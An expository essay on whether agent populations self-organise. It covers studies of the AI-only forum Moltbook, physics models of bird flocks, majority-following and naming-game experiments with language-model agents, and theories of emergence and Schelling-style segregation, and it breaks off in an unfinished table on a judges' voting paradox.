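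Gershenson and Heylighen are right that "this system organises itself" is an incomplete claim. But once an observer has specified the states, the boundary and the period, anyone with the same data can check whether order increased and where the control came from.

### Posting times on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents can post, is a large test case for the phrase "without external control". It opened in late January 2026. Most of its agents use OpenClaw, a program that runs on the owner's computer and connects a language model to other services. Within days, posts about machine consciousness, hostility to humans and a crustacean-themed religion called "Crustafarianism" made headlines as signs of emergent machine behaviour.

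Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out how much of this came from people. At the time, OpenClaw agents checked the forum on a regular cycle, usually every four hours or more, but an owner could tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore expected unprompted agents to post at regular intervals. He measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same mean, give a value well above 1.

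Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The remaining agents, 82% of the total of 55,932, had posted too rarely to classify. Li also traced six widely reported themes to their first posts, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

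For his main check, Li used a shutdown of Moltbook that followed a security breach on 31 January. He says it lasted 44 hours, although the times he states are about 68 hours apart. All access keys had been reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that human-operated agents returned first, as one would expect if irregular timing reflects human involvement.

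This check is weaker than it looks because an agent that posted both before and after the shutdown has one very long gap, which Li does not mention removing. Twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 68 hours give a coefficient of about 2, so an agent that was perfectly regular apart from the shutdown would count as human-influenced. Agents that returned quickly could therefore look irregular because of the shutdown. Li also contradicts his main conclusion by reporting that the share of autonomous agents rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributing the rise to scheduled agents resuming before people did.

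Timing is only indirect evidence of whether a person prompted an agent's posts. An agent that checks the forum on schedule but posts at random on one check in ten has a coefficient of 0.95 without any human prompting. The schedule also changed during Li's study. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook's instructions cut the interval between checks to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted at every check, with ten gaps of four hours and then forty of half an hour, would have a coefficient of about 1.2. Regular posting doesn't rule out human prompting either, because a person can schedule prompts at regular times.

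Zerhoudi and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from irregular timing. They found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their study, and took the rapid bursts as a sign of automated scripts. They counted comments as well as posts, so the results are not directly comparable, but irregular timing has more than one explanation. Li had no records of which posts people had prompted, so his percentages are a better measure of posting rhythms than of autonomy.

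### Control through instructions

An agent may still be following someone's instructions even when nobody prompts it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. We could treat these files as design, like the robots' drawing of a circle, as long as owners write them once and don't change them.

Moltbook's own instructions are harder to treat as design, because agents repeatedly download them from the forum's server and follow them. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six changes to these files. When new agents became subject to posting and commenting limits, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Daily posts fell by 48% after a redesign that told agents not to post merely because time had passed. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect, but comments received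 slightly more upvotes once upvoting became an explicit step. These comparisons have no control group, and one of the six changes had no visible effect. Still, the drop among new agents is large and closely matches what the limits restricted.

Many owners also keep intervening. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 owners and found that 50 had changed their agent's setup, 35 of them at least weekly. One owner interviewed for the study gave his agent the topic of food affordability, then broadened it to finance when the replies became repetitive. These reports are more direct evidence of outside control than posting times are. But the survey covered only agents whose posts were unusually distinctive, and fewer than one in five of the owners contacted gave a usable response.

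### Do the agents organise one another?

Self-organisation also requires a gain in structure. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, converted posts into numerical representations of their meaning. The average content of the forum hardly changed after the first few days, while individual posts remained diverse. But the average of tens of thousands of posts can be stable even if the agents ignore one another, so a stable average is not evidence of organisation.

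They therefore also tested whether agents influence one another. For each set of ten posts by an agent, they checked whether the agent's next ten were closer to the three highest-scoring posts in the set than to the three lowest-scoring. The results looked the same as when they shuffled the scores. Agents' posts also did not become more similar to posts they had commented on, and no fixed group of agents stayed influential. Other measures also suggest little influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of discussions no comment received a reply, and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts.

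Later studies find more structure, though not necessarily self-organisation. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed about 185,000 active agents and found statistical patterns familiar from human forums, such as very uneven activity and attention to posts that fades over time. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) placed 93.5% of agents in a barely active periphery around a small core. Such inequality could arise because some owners run their agents far more intensively than others. The same paper found that 164 collaborative technical discussions scored worse than similar threads with a single agent, though the collaborative ones may have involved harder problems.

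Lai and colleagues followed agents until mid-June and did find that each agent's weekly output became less varied over its first four weeks. Variety scores fell by about 0.013 per week, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and unrelated posts by different Reddit users score about 0.89. Agents active for at least eight weeks averaged 0.49, compared with 0.79 for similar Reddit users. Agents also became slightly more similar to one another, but this trend was much weaker and less certain.

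Narrower output is an increase in order, but an agent can become repetitive without influence from others. The best hint of mutual influence is that communities with more original agents also had more varied posts from everyone else. This is only a correlation, and it may exist because owners who like variety choose the same communities.

Whether Moltbook meets the condition of autonomy depends on where we draw its boundary:

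| Inside the system | Control from outside while it runs | Is it autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| The agents | Owners' prompts and revisions; the forum's instructions | No, except for behaviour that none of these determine |
| The agents and the forum's operators | Owners' prompts and revisions | Only where owners leave their agents alone |
| The agents, the operators and the owners | Little that these studies identify | Largely, but the operators' rules are central control, so any self-organisation they direct is weak |

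The headlines about emergent machine behaviour were based on the first boundary. The evidence for self-organisation is weakest with that boundary, because people kept changing the agents' instructions and the agents showed little sign of adapting to one another.

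## When can a population of agents be described like a physical system?

We can describe a population of agents like a physical system if each agent's behaviour depends mainly on a few averages, and if this dependence stays stable long enough to measure. Physicists have treated bird flocks this way since the 1990s, and language-model agents more recently. Order parameters work well for both, but tools that assume energy and equilibrium work less well because agents often violate those assumptions.

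### Flocks as moving magnets

The best-known flocking model began as a tool for film animation. *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds, 1987) gave simulated birds three rules, in decreasing order of priority: avoid collisions, match neighbours' velocity, and stay close to neighbours. Viewers immediately recognised the result as a flock, but Reynolds admitted that its validity was hard to measure objectively. He also noted that herring schools can be 17 miles long, and inferred that the effort a fish needs to stay in a school cannot depend much on the school's size.

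Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* (1995), kept only the matching of directions. Their particles all move at the same constant speed on a plane. At each step, a particle takes the average heading of all particles within a distance r, including itself, plus a random error:

θ(next) = ⟨θ⟩ᵣ + Δθ

The error Δθ can take any value between −η/2 and η/2 with equal probability, so η measures the noise. If a particle is heading at 10° and its two neighbours at 20° and 60°, its next heading is about 30° plus the error.

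The order parameter is the length of the average velocity divided by the speed of one particle. It is 1 if all particles move in the same direction and close to 0 if they move at random. If half move north and half east, it is 0.71. At high density and low noise, the particles settle on a common direction that no rule specifies. As the noise rises, the order parameter falls, and it approaches zero at a critical noise of about 2.9 radians, which means errors of up to 83° either way. (The paper gives the density for this result as 0.4 particles per unit area, but its particle numbers and cell sizes imply about 4.)

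Vicsek and colleagues concluded that order disappears continuously, as in a magnet heated without an outside field. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) defended this view with simulations of up to 131,044 slow-moving particles. But a finite system smooths out any jump, so a smooth curve could come from either a continuous or an abrupt transition. According to *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018), later work showed that the transition is abrupt, and more like a gas condensing into a liquid. Ordered and disordered regions can coexist at such a transition, and physicists were still studying this state in *Coexistence phase of the two-dimensional Vicsek model* (2026).

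### Why flocks can keep a common direction on a plane

If Vicsek's particles stood still and only turned, they would form a magnet whose spins can point anywhere in a plane. On a two-dimensional grid, such a magnet cannot keep one direction over unlimited distances at any temperature above zero. If one side of a block of L by L spins is turned by 90° relative to the other, with the turn spread evenly, neighbours along the turn differ by 90°/L. This adds energy proportional to 1/L² to each pair. There are about L² such pairs, so the total energy needed is roughly the same whatever the block's size. Heat can therefore twist regions of any size, and the common direction is lost. In three dimensions there are about L³ pairs, so the energy needed grows with L and order can survive. The Mermin-Wagner theorem makes the two-dimensional argument precise for systems in equilibrium with short-range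 interactions.

In *How birds fly together* (1995), John Toner and Yuhai Tu explained why flocks are different. Their theory replaces individual birds with the flock's density and average velocity, which vary smoothly from place to place. They built its equations from the terms that the symmetries of the problem allow, rather than deriving them from a particular rule for birds. The theory therefore covers many flocking models, much as universality lets one theory cover different magnets.

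A bird that turns the wrong way also moves the wrong way, so it meets new neighbours and carries the disturbance with it. In their longer 1998 paper, *Flocks, herds, and schools*, Toner and Tu show that these fluctuations improve the transport of information through the flock, which in turn suppresses the fluctuations. In two dimensions, this feedback is strong enough to preserve a common direction across a flock of any size. The theory also predicts two kinds of sound-like wave, with measurable speeds that depend on the wave's direction relative to the flight path.

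Motion alone does not explain the order in two-dimensional flocks. In *A Reanalysis of the Hydrodynamic Theory of Fluid, Polar-Ordered Flocks* (2012), Toner found that only the nonlinear terms that cannot exist in equilibrium stabilise it. Hal Tasaki's *Hohenberg-Mermin-Wagner type theorems for equilibrium models of flocking* (2020) extends the theorem to particles that move and align but remain in equilibrium. Toner also reopened the question of whether the theory gives exact exponents for two-dimensional flocks, which he and Tu had originally argued it does.

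### Measuring real starlings

Physicists have reconstructed the position and velocity of every bird in flocks of up to several thousand starlings. Using these data, Bialek and colleagues found in *Statistical mechanics for natural flocks of birds* (2011) that each bird interacts with a fixed number of neighbours, however dense the flock is. Vicsek's particles, by contrast, respond to all others within a fixed distance. Under that rule, a bird would interact with only an eighth as many neighbours if the flock spread out until its birds were twice as far apart. With a fixed number of neighbours, it loses none.

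Bialek and colleagues built their model from data instead of guessing a rule and simulating it. They measured how closely birds align with their nearest neighbours. Of the probability distributions that reproduce this measurement, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no structure beyond the data.

Suppose three birds fly in a row and each can turn only left or right. If birds 1 and 2 agree 80% of the time, and so do birds 2 and 3, the maximum-entropy model predicts that birds 1 and 3 agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The 68% is not an input to the model, so observers can test it. If birds 1 and 3 agree much more often, something other than alignment between neighbours must link them.

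The model correctly predicted how order spreads through entire starling flocks, with no parameters left to adjust. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), a review that also covers this work, reports excellent agreement between the model and the data, from the scale of a neighbourhood up to the whole flock. The model also correctly predicts that the distance over which birds' deviations from the average direction are correlated grows in proportion to the size of the flock.

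The fitted model describes how likely each arrangement of headings is, not the process that produces it. A flock therefore need not be in equilibrium, even though the model is mathematically identical to that of an equilibrium magnet with local interactions. *Social interactions dominate speed control in driving natural flocks toward criticality* (2013), which extends the method from birds' directions to their speeds, states that flocks are not in thermal equilibrium.

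### Language models that follow the majority

In a group of language-model agents, researchers can measure an agent's decision rule by asking it the same question many times. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had agents choose between two opinions with meaningless names, such as "k" and "z". At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the others' current opinions and then chose its own. The agents had no memory, and neither opinion was better than the other.

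If m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

P = ½ (1 + tanh(βm))

This is the curve for a spin in the mean-field magnet, with β in place of 1/T. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. The curve fitted nine of ten models in groups of 50. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, tended to go against small majorities.

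A lasting majority forms if β is above 1, but unanimity requires a higher β. When everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β). The expected number of dissenters in a group of N agents is therefore below one only if β is above roughly ½ ln N.

| Group size | β needed for unanimity | Expected dissenters if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 1.96 | 0.9 |
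| 1,000 | 3.45 | 18 |

For most models, β also falls as the group grows, and at some critical size it drops below the required value. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Beyond the critical size, the expected time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with the number of agents. De Marzo and colleagues report that the critical size rises with a model's score on a general knowledge test, though this trend is based on a handful of models from 2023 and 2024. They compare the critical size with the limit of about 200 often quoted for informal human groups.

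"Consensus fails" is a strong description of that point, because the curve predicts that about 96% of Llama 3 agents and 99% of GPT-4o agents would still agree at the values of β implied by the critical sizes. The majority disappears only if β falls to 1, so a designer who needs only a clear majority can use that less demanding threshold.

β declines as the group of agents grows, whereas adding spins to a magnet does not change how strongly each one responds to the average. We therefore can't measure β in a group of 20 and use it to predict a group of 500. Miscounting is an unlikely explanation for the decline, because De Marzo and colleagues found no major change in the models' performance on simple counting tasks when the lists were longer. The decline fits Reynolds's reasoning about herring, since each agent has to read the opinion of every other member.

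### Conventions that no agent prefers at first

Agents can also reach consensus without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired agents at random and had each pick a name from a list. Each agent gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent remembered its last five rounds but did not know it belonged to a larger population.

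Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten names settled on one with all four models tested, usually within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents and groups choosing among 26 names also reached consensus. In physical terms this is symmetry breaking, because all the names were equally good. But some names won more often than others, even with models whose first choices showed no significant preference.

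The bias comes from how agents respond to their own history. With the names Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M first 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third round, they chose M 56.3% of the time. An agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next in only 45%. So a single agent is biased, but testing it with an empty memory cannot reveal the bias.

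Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the losing name, to see how many were needed to overturn a convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the population with Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67% with Llama 2. Overturning the favoured name took more committed agents than overturning the less favoured one. With Llama 3.1, groups abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents. Physicists would compare this to a magnet that points against an outside field and can flip at the slightest disturbance.

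*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that the models may have read about this well-known game in training and may be reproducing its expected outcome. The experimenters respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the collective bias differs in strength and direction between models. The objection is more persuasive for the consensus than for the bias, because no account of the game gives a reason for M to beat Q. It matters less for the physical description, which uses the measured responses whatever their source.

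Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the game with newer models, a choice of two names, and many group sizes. Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size, every run that reached consensus ended with the same name. That size was two agents for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for a Qwen model choosing between "Black" and "White". Group size can also reverse a preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

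Unanimity was thus harder to reach in larger groups in De Marzo's experiment, while in Flint's the outcome became more certain as groups grew. In De Marzo's experiment, adding agents lengthened the list each agent saw, which weakened the majority force. An agent in Flint's naming game always responds to one partner and a short memory, so adding agents mainly averages out chance.

### Influence or shared bias?

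Agents that agree may have influenced one another, or they may all have had the same preference from the start. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, separated the two by placing small models on a square grid. Each agent saw the "yes" or "no" of its four neighbours and chose its own state. De Nobili fitted the responses with a coupling J, which measures the neighbours' influence, and a field h, which measures the built-in preference:

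log-odds of "yes" = 2(h + J × (neighbours saying yes − neighbours saying no))

For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest sampling temperature, the built-in preference for "yes" (h) was about 2.8 and the influence of each neighbour (J) was about 0.35. With these values, the formula gives an agent a 94% chance of saying "yes" even when all four neighbours say "no", compared with 6% if it had no built-in preference. The other two models responded even less to their neighbours, relative to their own preferences. De Nobili concludes that when such agents agree, they are repeating a single opinion.

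The choice of words probably explains much of this result. De Marzo and colleagues used meaningless letters because they had found that models strongly prefer "yes" to "no". De Nobili's conclusion therefore holds for his prompt, but it doesn't show that language models generally ignore their neighbours.

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) found much more influence in over 10,000 simulated communities, most with 32 agents. Agents connected by friendly and unfriendly ties exchanged written arguments about mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. The fitted model gives each agent its own leaning and each kind of tie its own strength. It predicted an agent's next opinion with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a measure that gives changed and unchanged opinions equal weight and on which guessing scores 50%.

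When the model was given only the starting opinions, its accuracy over the whole run fell to 61–77%, compared with 53–65% for assuming that no agent ever changes its opinion. The agents themselves partly limited accuracy, because repeated runs with identical starting conditions often ended differently. The model was better at predicting the overall mix of outcomes, such as the share of groups that switched majority, with an average error of three to five percentage points. It also predicted the next round with about 80% accuracy for a mixed group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

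### Small and varied groups

No finite group has a sharp phase transition, and most groups of agents have far fewer members than a piece of iron has atoms. Order parameters and response curves can still be used for these groups, but they give a probability for each possible outcome instead of a single outcome. In Flint and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew.

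Critical exponents are much less reliable in small systems. De Nobili's largest grids had only 35 agents on a side. One of the three models, Phi-4 mini, gave an exponent of 1.75, exactly the value for the two-dimensional Ising magnet. But its agents hardly responded to their neighbours, so they could not have had the long-range correlations that produce this exponent in a magnet. De Nobili treats the match as a coincidence. The other two models gave exponents of 1.02 and 2.01, so the results showed no sign of universality.

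Agents also differ in ways that atoms of one element do not. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, shows that a single average agent can stand in for all of them if they all react to the same population-wide signal. The error is then inversely proportional to the square root of the number of agents. If agents see different signals, the error may stop shrinking as agents are added. Suppose half of a population sees an even split and the other half sees m = 0.8, with β = 2. The first half chooses the leading opinion 50% of the time and the second half 96%, for an average of 73%. An average agent who sees m = 0.4 would choose it 83% of the time, and adding more agents does not reduce this error. A model can correct for this by keeping a separate average for each community, or a separate leaning for each agent, as El and colleagues do.

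In an equilibrium magnet, even weak random fields that vary from place to place destroy long-range order in up to four dimensions. *Hydrodynamic Theory of Flocking in the Presence of Quenched Disorder* (2018) predicts that a three-dimensional flock can keep long-range order despite such disorder.

### Influence that is not mutual

In a magnet, two spins influence each other equally, but agents can influence each other unequally. Suppose two robots each show a light in one of two colours. Robot A copies robot B's colour, while B shows the opposite of A's. If they take turns, they cycle through all four combinations of colours indefinitely. No energy function can describe them, because the energy would have to fall at every step and yet return to its starting value.

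El and colleagues assume symmetric ties, but their results suggest that influence is unequal. Agents who currently hold the correct answer to a mathematics problem influence the others more than agents who hold the wrong one. The starling model cannot detect one-way influence, because the correlation between two birds is the same whichever one is copying the other.

Response curves avoid this problem because they describe what each agent does without assuming that influence is mutual. Committed agents, who influence others but never change, are a simple case. If everyone else follows the mean-field curve, we can treat the committed agents as a fixed outside field. With β = 2, an established majority collapses once about 16% of the population is committed to the other opinion, and with β = 3 the threshold is about 24%. This calculation gives the same threshold whichever opinion the majority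 holds, so explaining the unequal thresholds that Ashery and colleagues found requires a bias term. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) includes such a term in its spin model. *Indirect tipping* (2026) calculates thresholds for many pairs of conventions and compares replacing one convention with another directly and doing so through intermediate conventions.

### No conserved energy and no equilibrium

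A flying bird burns food, the total momentum of Vicsek's particles changes whenever they align, and language-model agents have no energy in the physicist's sense. But the mathematics depends on a different condition, called detailed balance: in the long run, the system goes from any state X to any state Y as often as from Y to X. If this holds, we can give each state a number that works like an energy. The two robots don't satisfy this condition, because they go round their cycle in only one direction.

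In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether single agents satisfy detailed balance. They gave GPT-5 Nano a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26) and asked for another such word. For any three words, detailed balance requires the transition probabilities around the loop to have the same product in both directions. The data were consistent with this for 140 triples. But the states were words produced by one agent, so the result doesn't show whether a population satisfies the condition.

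In De Marzo's experiment, a population satisfies detailed balance automatically. Each update changes the number of supporters of an opinion by at most one, so every step from 20 supporters to 21 must eventually be matched by a step back. An energy-like landscape therefore exists for any response curve, not only for tanh. With three opinions, several communities or memory, the population can move through its states in a loop, so detailed balance has to be tested. De Nobili reports indirect signs that his grids violate it and leaves a direct test to future work.

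Without detailed balance, a system need not settle where its free energy is lowest, and theorems such as Mermin and Wagner's no longer apply. Order parameters can still describe the system, and Toner and Tu showed that continuum theories based on symmetry can too. Maximum-entropy models are still useful for describing snapshots.

### Memory and learning

A spin responds only to the present, whereas most useful agents remember. De Marzo's agents had no memory, and El's saw only the latest messages, so neither experiment tests this difficulty. Flint and colleagues solved it for the naming game by treating each possible memory as a separate state. With two names and five remembered rounds, there are 1,365 such states. They measured how the model responds in each one, and then calculated how the share of agents in each state changes:

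change in xₖ = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i moves to memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The equation also predicted exceptions, such as large Llama groups that never agree on "less" or "more".

This method soon becomes impractical. With ten names instead of two, there would be about ten billion possible memories, and an agent that keeps free-form notes has no fixed list of states at all. Learning is also a problem, because an agent that updates its policy during a run no longer follows the curve that researchers measured at the start.

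*Short-range interaction vs long-range correlation in bird flocks* (2014) reports that models of starling flocks give very similar estimates of the birds' interactions whether or not they include the birds' movement, as long as neighbours do not change places too quickly. Similarly, if agents learn slowly compared with the time a group takes to settle, we can treat their rule as fixed for a while and then measure it again. But there is no stable curve to measure if they learn as fast as the group settles.

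### Sensitivity to prompt wording

When De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of their prompt, the most capable models hardly changed their behaviour, while weaker ones varied somewhat. The names of the opinions mattered more. Swapping the names at random cancels a mild preference for one of them, but the models preferred "yes" so strongly that their response no longer followed the tanh curve even with swapping. De Nobili also found in preliminary tests that rewording a prompt could drastically change the balance between bias and influence.

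A model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, is also a poor substitute for physical temperature. De Marzo's response curves hardly changed between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0. In De Nobili's experiment, raising the temperature weakened both the bias and the neighbours' influence, at rates that differed between models. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) similarly finds that the effect of sampling temperature depends on the model's architecture.

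Changing the prompt is therefore more like replacing a magnet's material than heating the magnet. Measuring a response curve and calculating the group's behaviour from it still works, but the numbers apply only to one combination of model, prompt, option names and, in De Marzo's case, group size.

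## Which kinds of emergence need agents rather than particles?

Some group behaviour arises only if the members recognise a pattern in their group and act on it, which particles cannot do. Flocks and ant trails do not require this, since very simple simulated particles can reproduce them. Real birds and ants still differ from particles in where their rules came from, which changes what counts as evidence of emergence.

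### Where the structure comes from

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, call emergence "knowledge-out" when many simple, nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce complex structure. For example, a quartz crystal is piezoelectric, meaning it produces a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed or selected its atoms to do so. They call emergence "knowledge-in" when the system has absorbed structured information from a complex environment through evolution, learning or training. Their examples include bodily organs, stock indices and the abilities of language models.

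Knowledge-in emergence is harder to establish. A physicist who finds a simple local rule that produces a pattern has explained the pattern, because the rule contains so little. But if evolution or training has adjusted each part separately, the pattern may already be stored in the parts rather than arise from their interaction.

Suppose 100 robots on a grid of 128 by 128 cells form a ring. They may all run the same short rule about keeping a certain distance from their neighbours, in which case the ring comes from their interaction. Or training may have taught each robot its own cell. Specifying a cell takes 14 bits, so the robots together store 1,400 bits, which already describe the whole ring. The two rings would look the same, but an experimenter could tell them apart by copying one robot's program into all the others. The first group would still form a ring, while the robots in the second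 would all head for the same cell.

Krakauer and colleagues ask for evidence at both levels: a simplified description of the whole that still predicts its behaviour, and the local mechanism that produces that behaviour. They list flocking and stigmergy as knowledge-in emergence, because evolution shaped the way birds align and ants respond to pheromone. The model of ants on two equal bridges explains how the ants' choice rule produces a trail, but not why ants have a rule that leads most of them onto one bridge. Evolution may have favoured the rule because of its effect on how the colony behaves.

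Vicsek's simulated particles align without any such history. The same flocking pattern is knowledge-out in his simulation and knowledge-in among starlings, because the distinction depends on the history of the parts, not the form of the pattern. The distinction also matters for language-model agents. Critics who object that the models may have read about the naming game are suggesting that the agents' convention came from training data rather than from their interaction.

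### Patterns that the members recognise

In *Emergence and social dynamics*, the sociologist Gilbert (2023) uses "second-order emergence" for cases in which people recognise an emergent feature of their society and respond to it, which may change the feature. Examples are clubs, companies, the law and named districts such as Harlem. Once a group has a name, membership affects how others treat you.

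The preface to a 2008 symposium volume from AISB, a society for AI research, makes a related distinction. Emergence is "reflexive" if the agents are self-aware and can use language, and "non-reflexive" if they are not self-aware. This distinction is hard to apply to language-model agents, which use language but whose self-awareness is disputed.

Jean-Pierre Müller's definition avoids this problem. In his terms, emergence is weak if only an outside observer detects the pattern. According to Dessalles and colleagues, it is strong if the agents meet three conditions:

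1. They can observe and identify a phenomenon that involves the system as a whole.
2. They describe it in a different language from the one that describes the underlying interactions.
3. Identifying it changes their behaviour.

A traffic jam among drivers who see only the car ahead is weakly emergent in this sense. If a traffic service reports the jam and drivers choose another road, the emergence is strong. Dessalles and colleagues note that such reports often reduce jams, so drivers' knowledge of the pattern changes it.

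### A neighbourhood with a name

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows what recognition adds. In Gilbert's version, 1,050 green agents and 450 red ones live on a grid with 1,000 vacant patches. An agent is happy if enough of its neighbours on the eight surrounding patches share its colour.

If we place the agents at random, 58% of an agent's neighbours share its colour on average (0.7² + 0.3²). Gilbert considers this aggregation, not emergence, because a short formula gives the figure. Unhappy agents then wander until they find a patch where they are happy. Each move can make other agents unhappy and set off further moves. The average share of same-colour neighbours typically rises to 75–80%, even if agents tolerate neighbourhoods in which 70% are the other colour. The clusters survive even if 5% of the agents die at every step and agents of random colour replace them.

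None of this requires the agents to know about the clusters. Gilbert remarks that the model presumably applies equally to particles that clump together. He then adds two features, each in a separate version of the model.

One is house prices. The model assumes that red areas have more crime, which lowers the price of a patch:

price = (9 − red neighbours) / (9 − green neighbours)

A patch with six red neighbours and one green costs 3/8, or 0.38. With the colours reversed, it costs 8/3, or 2.67. Agents can move only to patches that cost less, or only slightly more, than their current one, so a green agent surrounded by reds cannot afford a green area. The clusters now restrict what agents can do, but each agent still needs to know only the price.

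The other feature is labels. If a patch has at least four red neighbours, it permanently becomes a "red" patch, and green agents no longer move there. The same applies with the colours reversed. Suppose four red agents live at the corners around a vacant patch, which becomes red. They later leave, and green agents fill all eight surrounding patches. The label keeps out green agents, who would otherwise be willing to move into the middle, and a red agent would be unhappy there because it would have no red neighbours, so the patch stays empty. Gilbert compares this effect to stereotyping.

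In Gilbert's version, the program does the counting and marks the patches, although Gilbert says that the agents recognise which patches are good for them. The agents only read the marks, much as ants smell pheromone, except that these marks never fade. Dessalles and colleagues suggest a version that puts the category into the agents. Each resident believes that it belongs to a community, that newcomers must live among their own colour, and that those who do not will face a penalty. If every mark on the grid were erased, Gilbert's agents would go back to judging patches by their neighbours, whereas these residents would continue to separate by membership.

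A spin in the mean-field magnet also responds to a property of the whole, the average magnetisation, but it responds to the actual average and not to a belief about it. Residents act on what they believe about their district, so if they believe a false report that it is in decline, they may sell their homes and so cause the decline. Ants are an intermediate case, because an artificial trail can mislead them, but they respond only to the smell just ahead and not to the trail as a whole.

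Unlike particles, agents can act on a representation of the whole, and that representation can be mistaken. They don't need much intelligence to do this. Robots that decide whether to enter a charging area by reading the number of occupants on a shared display arguably meet Müller's conditions, and an outdated display can mislead them. If a system has "strong" emergence in his sense, we can therefore infer that it has a particular kind of feedback, but little about how sophisticated its agents are.

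### Functions and norms

Thinking agents also produce patterns that none of them represents. In *Emergent Functionality Among Intelligent Systems*, Castelfranchi and Conte (1992) argue that emergent functions, such as those Steels studied in robots, can also occur among agents that plan. They define a function as an unintended effect of a behaviour that helps the behaviour recur. If a lion roars at another lion and a gazelle runs away, warning the gazelle is not a function of the roar, because the gazelle's escape does not help roaring recur. Informing other lions is a function if it has helped roaring persist over generations.

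The same distinction applies to cooperation. Their main example involves two people who want to destroy a painting:

| Kind of cooperation | Who has the joint plan? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nobody | They arrive separately, and while a guard deals with one, the other tears the painting |
| Intentional | Both participants | They agree that one will distract the guard |
| Out-designed | A third person | Someone who owns other works by the painter directs both, to make her own more valuable |
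| Functional | Nobody, but the result sustains the behaviour | Producers want sales and consumers want useful goods, and together they raise the quality of goods |

In the last case, everyone has a plan, but no one needs to plan to raise quality in general. Quality rises because consumers stop buying poor goods and producers then stop making them. Complex agents can therefore take part in a kind of emergence without needing to understand it.

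In other cases, the pattern does enter people's minds. Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, calls this feedback from an emergent social order to individual minds "immergence". In his account, people's beliefs determine which of their goals they pursue, so a social pattern can change what they intend by changing what they believe.

Rosaria Conte and colleagues applied this idea to norms. In their sense, a common practice becomes a norm when people come to believe they ought to follow it. Castelfranchi likewise distinguishes people who understand a norm and decide to comply from people who conform out of habit. Suppose everyone in an office keeps right in a busy corridor. Some may do this only because it is the easiest way to avoid collisions, and will walk down the middle when the corridor is empty. Others may believe keeping right is the rule, and will do it even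 when alone or correct a newcomer who does not. The agents in Ashery's naming game settle on a convention, but this alone does not show that a norm has immerged, because each agent can just repeat names that have recently worked.

### Can a group have a view that most of its members reject?

A group of agents, such as a court, a company or a team of programs, may also act as one agent with its own views and goals. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit illustrate this with a voting paradox that legal scholars had described earlier.

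Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
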